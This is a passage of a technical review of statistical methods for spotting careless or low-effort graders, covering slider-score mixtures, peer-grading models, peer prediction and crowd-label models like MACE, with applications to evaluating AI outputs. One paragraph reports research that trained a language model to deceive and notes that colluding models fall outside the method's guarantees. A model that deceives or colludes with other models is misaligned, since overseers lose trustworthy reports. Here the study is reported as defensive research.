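where pᵢ is the probability that the person is attentive given their answers, and ν is the strength of the pull. If ν is 2 and 95% of the sample is attentive, someone whose answers leave no doubt about their carelessness (pᵢ = 0) still gets an estimate of 0.63. If only 60% is attentive, the same person gets 0.40 and falls below the cutoff.

Ranking avoids this problem because the pull doesn't change people's order. An analyst could also apply the cutoff to 1 − pᵢ, the posterior class probability from the worked example, but Zhang and colleagues evaluated only the two methods above. They recommend ranking when few people are careless.

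Ranking catches more careless people than the cutoff does, but it also wrongly flags more attentive ones. In a sample with 15 people answering carelessly around the middle of the slider, the cutoff caught about eight of them and wrongly flagged almost nobody. Ranking caught about 14 but flagged about ten attentive people. That many false flags may be acceptable if they only trigger a second look at the grades, but not if they decide who gets paid.

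Some of these false flags arose because the model overestimated the share of careless people whenever their answers didn't fit a beta distribution. When careless people always stayed near one end of the slider, the model's average estimate was 7.5% for a true share of 5%, and 18.6% for a true share of 15%. The two-class model for five-point scales underestimated the share when careless people were straightliners.

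When 40% of people stayed near one end, the fitting procedure also reached a stable solution in only 68% of data sets. Longer runs raised this to 97%, but even ordinary runs took about an hour per data set.

The simulated items varied widely in difficulty, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge particularly favours the model. A batch of equally good AI outputs would be much harder for the model to handle, as it would be on five-point scales.

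### A normal mixture on the same data

To see whether the beta distribution was worth the trouble, the researchers fitted the basic normal mixture for unbounded scores to the same data. With 15% of people careless, ranking gave these results:

| Careless pattern | Careless people caught, beta | Attentive people flagged, beta | Careless people caught, normal | Attentive people flagged, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
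| Random, mostly near both ends | 95% | 1.5% | 94% | 26% |
| Always near one end | 97% | 5% | 71% | 35% |
| Random around the middle | 96% | 5% | 97% | 19% |

When careless people answered mostly near both ends, the normal mixture caught about as many of them as the beta mixture did, but it also flagged about 26% of the 255 attentive people. A cutoff of 0.5 reduced the false flags to 17%, but the model then missed a quarter of the careless people. When careless people always stayed near one end, the normal mixture missed two thirds of them at that cutoff, and it converged in only 51% of data sets, compared with 93% for the beta mixture.

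The results for careless answers around the middle help explain the failure. These answers came from a normal distribution cut off at 0 and 100, so the careless component of the normal mixture fitted them well. The mixture still flagged 19% of attentive people, probably because the attentive answers were skewed.

The comparison favours the beta mixture because the researchers generated the attentive answers from its equation. Real slider scores won't follow that equation exactly, so the beta mixture's advantage could be smaller in practice. But scores near the ends of any bounded scale are skewed, and a normal distribution can't represent that skew.

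### Sliders and five-point scales compared

Zhang and colleagues then reanalysed answers from 851 people who had rated statements about their height and sense of autonomy. Everyone answered the 18 items on sliders and then again on five-point scales. The beta mixture estimated that 8.0% of people were careless on the sliders, and a similar mixture for ordered categories estimated 4.7% on the five-point scales.

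The difference might mean that sliders encourage carelessness. Placing a handle may take more effort than picking one of five options, and Zhang and colleagues cite concerns that people tire of it sooner. But everyone used the sliders first, so the study can't separate the effect of the format from the effect of the order. Fatigue would normally make people more careless in the second half, but the models estimated less carelessness there. Having already thought about every statement once may have made it easier for people to answer consistently the second time. The two estimates also come from different models, and one may detect carelessness better than the other.

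The models often flagged different people as careless. Ranking flagged 69 people on the sliders and 40 on the five-point scales, but only 15 on both, compared with about three expected by chance. The two classifications matched for 91% of people, mostly because both classified nearly everyone as attentive. Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.23, where 1 is perfect agreement.

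Some people may have paid attention to one format and not the other. One or both models may also have misclassified many of them, and the data include no attention checks that could distinguish between these explanations. This weak agreement is a reason not to exclude a grader from a slider evaluation based on the model's classification alone.

### Exact 0s and 100s

Graders often push a slider all the way to the end, but the beta density can be zero or infinite there. At 100, for example, the factor (1 − x) is zero, so the density is zero if b is above 1 and infinite if b is below 1. In the worked example, an attentive grader's density for the good output is zero at 100, so the model would treat a single score of 100 as proof of carelessness.

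The usual quick fix is to move such scores slightly inwards, but the result depends on how far. If the analyst changes the 100 to 99.99, that single score gives a 94% probability of carelessness, compared with 24% for the same grader if the analyst changes it to 99.5.

Zero-and-one inflation handles the ends more carefully. It gives each end its own probability and uses the beta distribution only for the scores in between:

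P(x = 0) = p₀, P(x = 1) = p₁, otherwise x ~ Beta(a, b) with probability 1 − p₀ − p₁

For attentive graders, p₀ and p₁ must depend on the output. Suppose attentive graders give exactly 100 to an excellent output 40% of the time and to a poor output 1% of the time, while careless graders give exactly 100 to any output 10% of the time. If 10% of graders are careless, a grader who gives a score of 100 has a 3% probability of being careless if the output is excellent and a 53% probability if it is poor. With a single attentive rate of 20% for all outputs, the probability would be 5% in both cases, and the score would be almost useless for detecting carelessness.

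Estimating two extra probabilities for every output takes many graders. An analyst with few grades per output could instead make p₀ and p₁ depend on δⱼ. The model would then give better outputs a higher probability of a perfect score.

The slider's starting position can create another spike. If the handle starts at 50, a grader who clicks through without touching it may submit a 50. Software can record whether the grader moved the handle, which is much better evidence of careless grading than the score itself.

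### Round numbers and interval censoring

Many people round their scores to multiples of 5 or 10. This clustering, called heaping, conflicts with the assumption that scores are continuous, because exact repeats would then almost never occur. Heaping also allows the careless class to collapse onto one grader, as can happen in a normal mixture. If someone gives all ten outputs a score of 80, Beta(m, n) concentrates more tightly on 80 as m and n increase in a 4 to 1 ratio. The broad priors that Zhang and colleagues put on m and n would not prevent this.

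Interval censoring treats a rounded score as a range. If a grader uses multiples of 5, a score of 80 means anything from 77.5 to 82.5, and its probability is

P(80) = F(0.825) − F(0.775)

where F(x) is the probability of a score no higher than x. The collapse disappears, because a probability can't exceed 1 however narrow the distribution becomes. A score of 100 now means anything above 97.5, so the ends need no special treatment either. In the worked example, a single 100 for the good output now gives a 12% probability of carelessness, hardly more than the 10% we started with.

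Even with interval censoring, the model can give too much weight to a surprising score at either end. Under Beta(2, 8), an attentive grader would almost never give the poor output more than 97.5, so a single 100 would seem to prove that the grader was careless. But a careful grader could misread which end of the slider is good. Including a small separate probability for such mistakes would keep the model from labeling that grader careless because of one score.

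The analyst also needs to know how coarsely each grader rounds. If a grader uses only multiples of 10, the scores need intervals of 10 points. If a grader gives scores like 83 and 67, they need intervals of one point. Some graders do both, using tens for ordinary outputs and finer steps for excellent ones. Coarse rounding isn't carelessness if the scores still follow the quality of the outputs.

Evaluators can avoid guessing by fixing the steps in advance. In *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), professional translators graded English–Japanese machine translations in steps of 5%. Each range had a description, so 65–80%, for example, meant a good translation needing light proofreading. The average difference between two people's scores for the same translation was 13.4 points, compared with 15.9 under an older protocol without these steps. The new protocol also had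 clearer guidelines and a tutorial, so the steps may not have caused the improvement.

The same study suggests that recording scores in steps of 5 instead of single points loses little information, because a translator's repeat scores differ by more than 5 points on average. When translators graded the same translation twice under the new protocol, their two scores differed by an average of 5.5 points in the small trial and 8 to 14 points in a larger one with different translators.

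Labels along the slider may also create heaps. *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2024) describes the protocol from *Error Span Annotation* as showing graders the label "Most meaning preserved and few grammar mistakes" at 66%. A grader who thinks this fits may well choose 66 rather than 64 or 69. A heap there would reflect the instructions rather than a lack of attention.

### Language models that favour certain scores

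Language models also cluster their scores, sometimes more than people do. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5-mini to grade the same answers on 13 scales. On a scale from 0 to 5, it gave the maximum in 79% of 2,284 evaluations. Many of those answers may have deserved a 5, but a further test showed a bias toward particular numbers. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, the model gave 7.0, which is only 80% of the way up the scale, in 58% of cases.

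Moving from a 0–5 to a 0–100 scale had a smaller effect. After conversion to a common range, 5% to 9% of scores changed by more than ten points on five of the six tests, and 24% did on the sixth, which tested instruction following. An analyst who pools scores from different scales could mistake such changes for careless grading. On the awkward scales, telling the model to give the maximum to a fully correct or excellent answer greatly reduced the discrepancies.

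A model can use very few numbers and still grade according to content. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 graded 15 Thai bar-exam essays on a scale marked in half points and gave each essay either 3.5 or 7.5. Its written justifications were coherent legal analyses. A beta distribution would describe these scores badly, and a repetition index would flag them, but they may still separate better essays from worse ones. When a grader uses only a few values, treating them as ordered categories, as on a five-point scale, makes more sense.

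Other models bunch their scores at the top. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) reports that Qwen models scoring mathematical solutions from 1 to 10 mostly gave scores near 10, while GPT-OSS models spread theirs across the scale. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), answers that people preferred often received more than 8 out of 10, and the rejected ones scored only slightly lower. When good and bad answers get such similar scores, the classes in a mixture model are poorly separated.

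Some researchers try to prevent default or rounded scores through the prompt. *CARE* (2026) instructs the model to use the whole range from 0 to 100 and not to default to 50 or round to multiples of 5 without good reason. *Taming Variability* (2025) asks for scores with one decimal place and includes examples of low, middling and high scores. These prompts may make scores look more continuous without making them more accurate, since a model can add a decimal place without reading the answer more closely.

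A longer scale doesn't guarantee better agreement either. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six language models score 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Both groups could give fractional scores on all three scales, so the shorter ones were not necessarily coarser. Overall, people and models agreed best on the 0–5 scale and worst on the 0–10 scale. The study didn't measure carelessness, so it doesn't show which scale makes careless graders easiest to detect.

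## Peer graders who skip the work

Grading another student's essay is much more like evaluating AI outputs than answering a questionnaire about yourself is. The grader judges someone else's work, and nobody knows in advance what grade it deserves. If one student gives an essay a 3 and another gives it a 5, the analyst has to estimate both the essay's quality and the graders' accuracy from the same grades. Researchers developed the models below for student work and have not tested them on people grading AI outputs.

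### True grade, bias and reliability

Piech, Huang and colleagues (2013), in *Tuned Models of Peer Assessment in MOOCs*, proposed a model for massive open online courses (MOOCs), which have too many students for the staff to grade. Their basic version, PG1, gives each submission u a true grade sᵤ. Each grader v has a bias bᵥ, which is positive for generous graders and negative for harsh ones, so it is severity with the sign reversed. Each grader also has a reliability τᵥ, which is 1 divided by the variance of that grader's errors after removing the bias. A reliability of 1 means that the errors have a standard deviation of 1, and a reliability of 4 means 0.5. The grade that v gives to u is then

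gᵤᵥ ~ N(sᵤ + bᵥ, 1/τᵥ)

where the second entry is the variance. The model also assumes that true grades follow a normal distribution around the class average μ, that biases average zero, and that reliabilities follow a gamma distribution, which allows only positive values.

The researchers tested the model on 63,199 peer grades from two runs of an online course on human–computer interaction. The staff had hidden a few submissions among those that everyone graded, and each received about 160 grades. The researchers repeatedly drew four of those grades at random, estimated the submission's grade from them, and compared the estimate with the average of all its grades. The course's method, taking the median of four grades, had a root-mean-square error of 7.95 percentage points in the first run and 6.43 in the second. The best version of the model reduced these to 5.30 and 4.73.

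About 95% of the improvement came from correcting for bias. Estimating a separate reliability for each grader added almost nothing, and in simulated data it made a notable difference only when students graded more than ten submissions. This matters for detecting carelessness because PG1 can represent it only as low reliability or unusual bias. If a student reads half the essays and grades the rest without reading them, PG1 assigns the student one middling reliability for all of them.

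### Graders who report the average

A student who grades without reading can look more reliable than one who reads every essay. Suppose true grades on a scale from 0 to 5 have an average of 3.5 and a standard deviation of 0.8, while honest graders make errors with a standard deviation of 1. A student who gives every essay 3.5 has a root-mean-square error of 0.8, lower than that of the honest graders. Uniformly random grades would have an error of 1.9 and be much easier to notice.

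The class average has the lowest expected squared error of any constant grade, because a constant grade's expected squared error is the variance of the true grades plus the squared distance between the constant and the class average. *Optimization of Scoring Rules* (Li, Hartline and colleagues, 2020) describes the same strategy in courses where staff reward students for predicting the true marks. A student who doesn't read the submission does best by reporting the class average for each criterion.

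Zarkoob, d'Eon and colleagues (2022), in *Better Peer Grading through Bayesian Inference*, added this behaviour to PG1. In their model, each time student v grades an essay, the student makes an effort with probability eᵥ. With effort, the grade follows PG1. Without effort, it comes from

(1 − ε) N(μ, 1/τ_L) + ε Uniform(0, M)

where M is the highest possible grade and τ_L determines how tightly low-effort grades cluster around the class average. The small uniform part, with ε at 5%, covers habits such as giving everything a very low grade. The hidden state belongs to one student's grading of one essay, just as the response-time model for questionnaires has a hidden state for each screen. The model assumes that effort doesn't depend on the essay, although students may well be more tempted to skip the long ones.

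Suppose the class average is 3.5, honest grades have a standard deviation of 1 around the true grade, and low-effort grades have a standard deviation of 0.5 around the class average. Suppose also that 20% of grades are low-effort, and ignore the uniform part. A low-effort student reports 3.5 with a density of 0.80. If the essay deserves 3.5, an honest student does so with a density of 0.40, and Bayes' rule gives

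P(low effort) = 0.2 × 0.80 / (0.2 × 0.80 + 0.8 × 0.40) = 0.33

If the essay deserves 5, the honest density falls to 0.13 and the probability of low effort rises to 0.61.

For the average essay, no single grade can produce a probability above 0.33. An analyst who flags only grades with a probability above 0.5 could therefore catch graders only on unusually good or bad essays.

Rubrics with several components provide more evidence, because the model multiplies the densities across them. If a student gives 3.5 on all four components, the probability of low effort is 0.80 for an essay that deserves 3.5 on each and above 0.99 for one that deserves 5 on each. But multiplying the densities assumes that an honest student's errors on the four components are independent. A student who reads the essay, forms one overall impression and gives the same grade four times could look as if they had skipped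 it.

### Fitting the model by Gibbs sampling

The true grades, biases, reliabilities and effort all depend on one another, so there is no simple formula for estimating them together. Gibbs sampling starts with random values for all of them and then redraws one at a time, using the current values of the others. For an essay's true grade, the new value comes from a normal distribution centred on

[τₛμ + Σ τᵥ(gᵤᵥ − bᵥ)] / [τₛ + Σ τᵥ]

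The sums include only the graders currently marked as having made an effort, and τₛ is 1 divided by the variance of true grades. The estimate is a weighted average of the class average and the bias-corrected grades. The algorithm then redraws each grader's bias, reliability and effort probability. It also redraws whether each grade was low-effort, using the calculation from the worked example.

Suppose three students with no bias and a reliability of 1 give an essay 5, 5 and 3.5, and true grades have a standard deviation of 1 around 3.5. If the algorithm treats all three students as having made an effort, its estimate of the true grade centres on 4.25. At that value, the third grade has a 40% probability of being low-effort. The algorithm uses this probability to classify the grade at random. If it classifies the grade as low-effort, the estimate moves to 4.5, where the probability is 45%.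 The algorithm repeats these steps many times, and the share of rounds in which it classifies a grade as low-effort is that grade's posterior class probability.

Gibbs sampling shows how uncertain each estimate is, while the EM algorithm gives only a single set of estimates. An instructor can then see whether a student's low effort score rests on strong evidence or on four ambiguous grades. For PG1, Piech and colleagues found the two methods almost equally accurate, but EM took 7 seconds and Gibbs sampling about 5 minutes. Each fit of the full effort model took about 8 hours of processor time.

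### Rounded grades as ranges

Most rubrics allow only whole grades, so no grader in the worked example could report 3.5. Zarkoob and colleagues therefore use interval censoring, as for rounded slider scores, and treat a 4 as any private judgement between 3.5 and 4.5.

Ignoring the rounding can make students look more or less reliable than they are. Students who all report 4 appear to agree perfectly, even if their judgements ranged from 3.6 to 4.4. Students can also appear to disagree when their judgements were almost the same. For example, two unbiased students whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.25 will report the same grade about 91% of the time if the essay deserves 3.0, but only half the time if it deserves 3.51.

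Rounding also hides low effort. With the figures from the worked example, the probabilities become:

| Reported grade | Essay deserves 3.5 | Essay deserves 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 3.5, no rounding | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| 4, after rounding | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| 3, after rounding | 0.26 | 0.66 |

A low-effort student whose usual grade rounds up to 4 is hard to catch even on an excellent essay, because many honest students would also give the essay a 4.

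### Four courses and a simulated one

Zarkoob and colleagues applied the model to four offerings of a university course on the ethics of computing. About 120 students in each offering wrote 11 weekly essays, and four or five classmates graded each essay from 0 to 5 on structure, evidence, subject matter and English. Teaching assistants also graded some essays, but mostly ones that looked suspicious, so these were not representative enough to test the model's accuracy. The researchers instead withheld a tenth of the peer grades at a time and measured how well the model predicted them.

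Removing effort from the model made these predictions significantly worse in the first two offerings, but not in the last two. The researchers note that the later offerings discouraged low-effort grading more, which would leave less of it to detect. Removing the censoring made predictions significantly worse in all four. Either change moved students' final grades by only 0.05 to 0.15 points on average.

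The study had no separate measure of effort, such as the time students spent on each essay, so better predictions don't prove that the students who gave the low-effort grades had skipped the reading. The researchers suggest adding grading time and typing speed.

The best-fitting low-effort distribution also varied between offerings, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in one, as in the worked example, and 1 in the other three. If honest errors also have a standard deviation of 1, low-effort and honest grades for an average essay follow the same distribution, so a grade for such an essay doesn't change the initial 20% probability of low effort.

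To check whether the model could recover effort, the researchers simulated courses in which they knew the true values. Each course had 120 students, who graded four essays a week. The rank correlation between estimated and true effort was only 0.3 after one week and rose to about 0.7 with more weeks of data. Reliability was easier to estimate, with a correlation of 0.6 after one week and 0.9 after eight. These figures are optimistic because the simulated students behaved exactly as the model assumes.

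The estimates of effort were not very sensitive to wrong assumptions about how common effort was, but they became much less accurate when the assumption about how tightly low-effort grades cluster around the average was wrong. This is a serious weakness, because an analyst seldom knows in advance how people grade work they haven't read.

Evidence suggests that some graders who skip the work don't report the average. Piech and colleagues found that students who graded unusually quickly were inconsistent and tended to give slightly inflated grades. Many of the crowd workers whom Ji and colleagues hired to rate chatbots tried giving high scores to everything. With the figures from the worked example and a uniform part of 5%, a 5 for an average essay has only a 3% probability of being low-effort, so a student who gives everything a 5 would mostly look generous.

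Attentive students can also give grades close to the average. In the online course, students tended to grade weak submissions too high and strong ones too low. PG1 adds the same bias to every grade, so it can't represent this pattern. The effort model could therefore misclassify a cautious student who reads everything as one who reads nothing.

### Trusted graders and gold items

Peer grades alone don't show whether the majority is right. Suppose an essay deserves a 5, but three of its four graders don't read it and report 3.5, while the fourth reads it and gives a 5. If all four grades are treated as honest under the assumptions of the Gibbs example, the estimated true grade is 3.8, and the student who read the essay has the largest error relative to that estimate.

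A trusted grade can correct this. If an instructor with a reliability of 16 also gives the essay a 5, the estimate rises to 4.7. If we treat each estimate as exact, the probability that any one of the 3.5s was low-effort rises from 34% to 51%. The instructor's grade also improves the estimates for the other essays these students graded, because it provides evidence about how often they make an effort.

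Zarkoob and colleagues used two kinds of trusted grades. Teaching assistants graded between 474 and 644 essays in each offering, and the researchers fixed their effort at 1 so that the model could not classify their grades as low-effort. The model still estimated the assistants' biases and reliabilities, since a diligent assistant can be harsh or inconsistent. The whole staff also agreed on grades for 60 to 84 "calibration" essays, which work as gold items. The model treated these as grades from one instructor with full effort and a reliability of 16.

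The model also estimated a bias for this instructor, so the calibration grades didn't completely fix the scale. If every true grade were one point higher and every bias one point lower, the model would predict the same grades. Only its prior assumptions about the average true grade and biases rule out such a shift. An analyst who wants the staff's standard to define the scale can set the instructor's bias to zero.

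Gold items are most useful when their known grades are far from the average. In the worked example, a grade of 3.5 on a gold essay with a known grade of 3.5 can't raise the probability of low effort above 0.33, while the same grade on an essay with a known grade of 5 gives a probability of 0.61. Gold items also have to be hard to recognize. Students in the online course didn't know that staff had graded one of the five submissions they received for each assignment.

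Trusted grades cost money, so courses try to use them where they matter most. *Mechanical TA 2* (Zarkoob, Abdolhosseini and Leyton-Brown, 2021) describes software that automates calibration and spot checks and sorts students into pools by how well they grade. In the ethics course, the assistants mostly checked essays with suspiciously high averages, strong disagreement, or graders with a poor record. This finds problems efficiently, but it leaves no representative sample for measuring accuracy, as the study of that course shows. Adding a few randomly chosen checks would solve this.

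### What a panel of AI graders could borrow

A panel that grades AI outputs against a rubric is structured much like a class of peer graders, so the simulations offer some guidance on how to divide its work. Having each student grade more essays greatly improved the estimates of effort but barely improved the estimated grades of the essays. Having more students grade each essay mainly improved the estimated grades. The average error in those grades was 0.52 points with one grader per essay and 0.41 with four, compared with the 0.48 expected from a single teaching assistant.

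An evaluation with one or two grades per output and a few outputs per grader would do badly on both counts. Even after each simulated student had graded 40 essays on four components, the model ranked the students by effort only roughly correctly. A panel with a limited budget might do better with fewer graders who each grade more outputs, as long as several of them grade the same ones.

The low-effort distribution needs to match how low-effort graders on the panel score. If most outputs are good, the average may be close to the top of the scale, and a grader who gives high scores without reading will be nearly right most of the time. Zarkoob and colleagues recommend adapting the distribution to the low-effort behaviour found in spot checks. In AI evaluation, this could mean centring it on the top grade or on the grading form's default score.

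A panel also provides less information about its graders than a course does. Piech and colleagues found that students with higher grades tended to be more reliable graders, and their most accurate model used this link. It didn't help in the ethics course, and it significantly worsened predictions in two of the four offerings. *Unfolding the Network of Peer Grades* (Mignemi, Chen and Moustaki, 2024) treats the class as a network in which every grade connects two students, and its model can estimate how strongly students' own grades are linked to their reliability as graders. People who grade a chatbot's answers usually submit no comparable work of their own, so gold items have to supply the missing information.

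The ethics course also allowed for uncertainty in its reliability estimates. Students whose reliability could plausibly be poor had to do extra grading, which gave them practice and provided more data for the model. But their mark for grading was based on the highest plausible estimate of their reliability. An evaluation could likewise send more gold items to graders whose reliability is uncertain, while basing their pay on the highest plausible estimate.

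### Paying graders for agreement

Peer prediction is meant to prevent low effort by paying graders according to how their reports compare with others'. In the simplest version, two people grade the same item and are paid if they agree. Reading carefully is the best way to match others who read carefully, but graders also match if they all give the top grade without reading. *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems* (2019) mentions this case, in which all students grade an assignment favourably whatever its quality.

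A common remedy is to take how often two graders agree on the same item and subtract how often their grades for different items would match by chance. Suppose half the answers are good and half are bad, and honest graders judge each correctly 80% of the time. Two of them agree on 68% of answers, and chance agreement is 50%, so the average reward is 0.18. If everyone always says "good", both figures are 100% and the reward is zero.

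Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, show why this isn't enough. Graders can coordinate on something obvious at a glance, such as an essay's length or its spelling mistakes. If everyone calls the longer half of the answers good and the shorter half bad, they always agree, and the reward is 0.50, far more than honest graders earn. They prove that if a payment rule uses only the graders' reports and is designed without knowledge of how their signals are distributed, it can't guarantee that honest effort pays best, because it can't distinguish the signal the designer wanted from the others.

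The effort model has the same weakness. It assumes conditional independence, so if all the graders judge chatbot answers by their length, it will count their agreement as evidence of effort and reliability. Grades from trusted graders who read the answers can reveal this error.

Once trusted graders are available, peer prediction may not be worth adding. Gao and colleagues compared it with a simpler scheme that checks some grades against a trusted grader's and pays a fixed amount for the rest. The simpler scheme needed fewer checks than any applicable peer-prediction method they knew of. It also gave a stronger guarantee, because honest effort was a student's best choice whatever the other students did.

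Payments from peer prediction are also a poor measure of how well someone graded. Burrell and Schoenebeck (2021), in *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction*, tested several methods on simulated classes and on four semesters of grades from a university algorithms course. Most of the standard methods measured grading quality less accurately than simple baselines, and the methods that measured it best were easy to exploit. Combining the payments with a statistical model such as PG1 improved both accuracy and resistance to exploitation in some cases.

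In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) applied peer prediction to language models that answer questions, rather than to graders. An answer earns a high score if it helps a second, often much weaker, model predict what other models will answer. Training on these scores restored most of the accuracy that an 8-billion-parameter model had lost when the researchers trained it to deceive. Their theorems cover a model that deceives on its own, but not several that collude.

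## Crowd workers who label without looking

Many AI evaluations ask annotators for a label instead of a score, such as whether a chatbot's answer is harmful. The peer-grading models measure how far a score is from the truth, which isn't possible with labels. An analyst can still check which labels an annotator confuses with which, and whether the labels depend on the item at all. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the classic model for this in 1979.

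### A hidden truth and a table of errors

In the Dawid–Skene model, the latent class belongs to the item and is its true label. Each annotator j has a confusion matrix Γʲ, whose entry Γʲ(h, l) is the probability that the annotator reports label h when the true label is l. If pₗ is the share of items whose true label is l, and aᵢⱼ is the label that annotator j gave to item i, then

P(true label of item i is l | all its labels) ∝ pₗ × Πⱼ Γʲ(aᵢⱼ, l)

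The product assumes conditional independence, meaning that annotators' errors are unrelated once the true label is fixed.

Nobody knows the true labels or the matrices, so the EM algorithm alternates between estimating each item's true label and re-estimating each annotator's matrix.

The model has no careless class, but a pure guesser is easy to recognize in it, because the probability of each label is the same whatever the truth:

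| Annotator | Says "harmful" when the item is harmful | Says "harmful" when the item is harmless | Spammer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads carefully, with some errors | 90% | 20% | 0.49 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Always says "harmless" | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Reads carefully but swaps the two labels | 10% | 80% | 0.49 |

A guesser's label multiplies the probability of every possible true label by the same number, so it has no effect on the estimated truth. An annotator who swaps the labels is wrong most of the time, but their labels are still informative, and the model can reverse them.

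The last column shows a spammer score, which ranks annotators by how much their labels depend on the truth. For two labels, it is the squared difference between the two percentages. *Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks* (Raykar and Yu, 2012) uses such a score in an algorithm that repeatedly removes the worst annotators and re-estimates the labels from the rest. On simulated and real data, the algorithm's labels were at least as accurate as those of earlier methods, with far fewer annotators.

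Accuracy would be a poor substitute for the spammer score. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which only 5% of messages are toxic. A worker who always answers "not toxic" is right 95% of the time, probably more often than many people who read the messages, but has a spammer score of zero. A score near zero doesn't prove carelessness, since someone who reads every message but can't tell which are toxic would get it too.

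### A switch for guessing

MACE, short for Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation, adds the missing careless state. Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*, give each annotator a hidden switch for every item. With probability θⱼ, the annotator's competence, annotator j tries and reports the true label. Otherwise the annotator guesses, choosing label a with a probability ξⱼ(a) that is the same for every item:

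P(aᵢⱼ = a | true label is t) = θⱼ × [1 if a = t, otherwise 0] + (1 − θⱼ) × ξⱼ(a)

A pure guesser has a competence of zero. The guesser clicks at random if ξⱼ is even across the labels, and straightlines if all the probability is on one label. MACE's equation allows both patterns, and Hovy and colleagues tested both, although *Data Quality in Crowdsourcing and Spamming Behavior Detection* (2024) describes MACE as covering only people who always choose a preferred answer.

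MACE needs less data than Dawid–Skene when there are many labels. With five labels, a confusion matrix has 20 free probabilities per annotator, while MACE has five. MACE has fewer because it assumes that people who try are always right, which Hovy and colleagues admit is unrealistic. The careful annotator in the table above has a competence of 0.7 in MACE, because with two labels the competence equals the difference between the two percentages. The model therefore treats this person as guessing on 30% of items, although the person read them all and made honest errors.

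Suppose three annotators have competences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, guess evenly between labels 0 and 1, and answer 1, 1 and 0. Both labels are equally likely to be true beforehand. The probability of these answers is

- 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.40 = 0.342 if the true label is 1
- 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.003 if the true label is 0

The probability that the true label is 1 is therefore 0.342 / 0.345, or about 0.99. If the true label is 1, the third annotator must have been guessing, because anyone who tries is right. If it is 0, there is a two-thirds chance that the third annotator guessed and happened to be right. Overall, the probability that this annotator was guessing is 0.997. For the other two annotators, the probability of guessing falls from 10% to 6% and from 20% to 12%.

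The next step re-estimates each annotator's competence as the average probability, over all their items, that they were trying. Hovy and colleagues repeated the two steps 50 times from each of 100 random starts. They also tried a prior that favours competences near 0 or 1, on the theory that annotators tend to try either almost always or almost never.

"Learning Whom to Trust with MACE" tests the model on three language tasks with known expert answers: deciding whether one sentence follows from another, which of two events came first, and which sense a word has. The table shows how each measure correlates with the share of items an annotator labelled correctly.

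| Task | Average agreement with others | Average Cohen's κ | MACE | MACE with the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence follows | .78 | .70 | .87 | .91 |
| Order of events | .73 | .80 | .88 | .90 |
| Word sense | .81 | .13 | .44 | .90 |

The estimated labels improved less than the estimates of competence. MACE got 93% of the labels right on the first task and 94% on the second, compared with 90% and 93% for a majority vote. On word senses, both got 99%. MACE's advantage grew when most of the annotators were bad. In simulated pools of 20 annotators, it recovered the correct labels with fewer good annotators than a majority vote needed. Annotators who always chose the first label did more damage than those who chose at random.

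### How a sincere dissenter looks

All three tasks had correct answers, so disagreeing with the consensus usually meant being wrong. Someone judging whether a joke is offensive can read it closely and still disagree with the others, and MACE has no way to represent that.

Suppose one annotator reads every item and sincerely disagrees with the consensus on 40% of them, equally often in each direction. Another guesses on 80% of the items and matches the consensus on half of those guesses, so also disagrees on 40% of the items. MACE gives both a competence of 0.2. If the third annotator in the worked example were the sincere dissenter, the model would still assign a 99.7% probability to that annotator having guessed.

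Even if the third annotator had a competence as high as 0.9, a single disagreement with the other two would imply a 91% probability that they guessed on that item.

Keeping dissenters in the data doesn't preserve their views if the model weights each label by its worker's estimated competence. A label from a worker with a competence of 0.9 multiplies the odds that it is correct by 19, compared with 1.5 for a worker with a competence of 0.2.

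Annotators who share a minority view tend to depart from the consensus on the same items. If two people each depart from it on 40% of items, they should both depart on about 16% if they are guessing, but could both depart on nearly 40% if they share a view. MACE and Dawid–Skene allow only one true label per item, so neither can represent this overlap as a second legitimate opinion.

### What spam filters removed

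Fleisig and colleagues tested whether filters remove careless people or dissenters. They needed datasets that had several people's answers to each question and kept the answers of people whom the creators had marked as spammers. Only two of the 22 datasets they considered qualified. The first, from *DICES Dataset*, contains chatbot-safety ratings from 123 raters, 19 of whom were marked as spammers. The second is a survey in which 207 MTurk workers, 40 of whom were marked, used a seven-point scale to answer 16 questions about their experiences of crowd work. Only the first involves people grading AI outputs.

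The researchers compared three ways of scoring people:

- MACE's competence.
- The worker quality score from CrowdTruth, a framework that measures how well a worker agrees with the other workers and with the combined label, and counts disagreement less on ambiguous items.
- Average Cohen's κ with every other person.

They removed the lowest-scoring people a few at a time and compared the results with removing people at random.

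Removing someone improves the classification only if that person is more likely than not to be a spammer. On the survey, no method classified people more accurately than leaving everyone in, so at every cutoff at least half of the people removed were not marked as spammers. On the safety ratings, MACE and κ did better than leaving everyone in as long as they removed fewer than 10% of raters, and did best at 2% to 4%, or about two to five people. CrowdTruth soon did worse than leaving everyone in as it removed more raters.

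To find out why, the researchers added two kinds of synthetic spammers. Some answered at random, and others always gave the most common answer in the dataset.

| Spammers | Chatbot-safety ratings | Survey of crowd workers |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, random answers | All three methods worked | All three methods worked |
| Synthetic, always the most common answer | MACE found them all; the others failed | All three methods failed |
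| Real, marked by the datasets' creators | MACE and κ helped slightly | No method helped |

People who always give the most common answer often agree with others, so they score well on measures of agreement. MACE can model people who always give the same answer, but it failed on the survey because most questions had the same most common answer. People who always gave that answer matched the model's estimate of the truth every time and looked more competent than the people who had read the questions. The same could happen in a safety evaluation where nearly every output is harmless.

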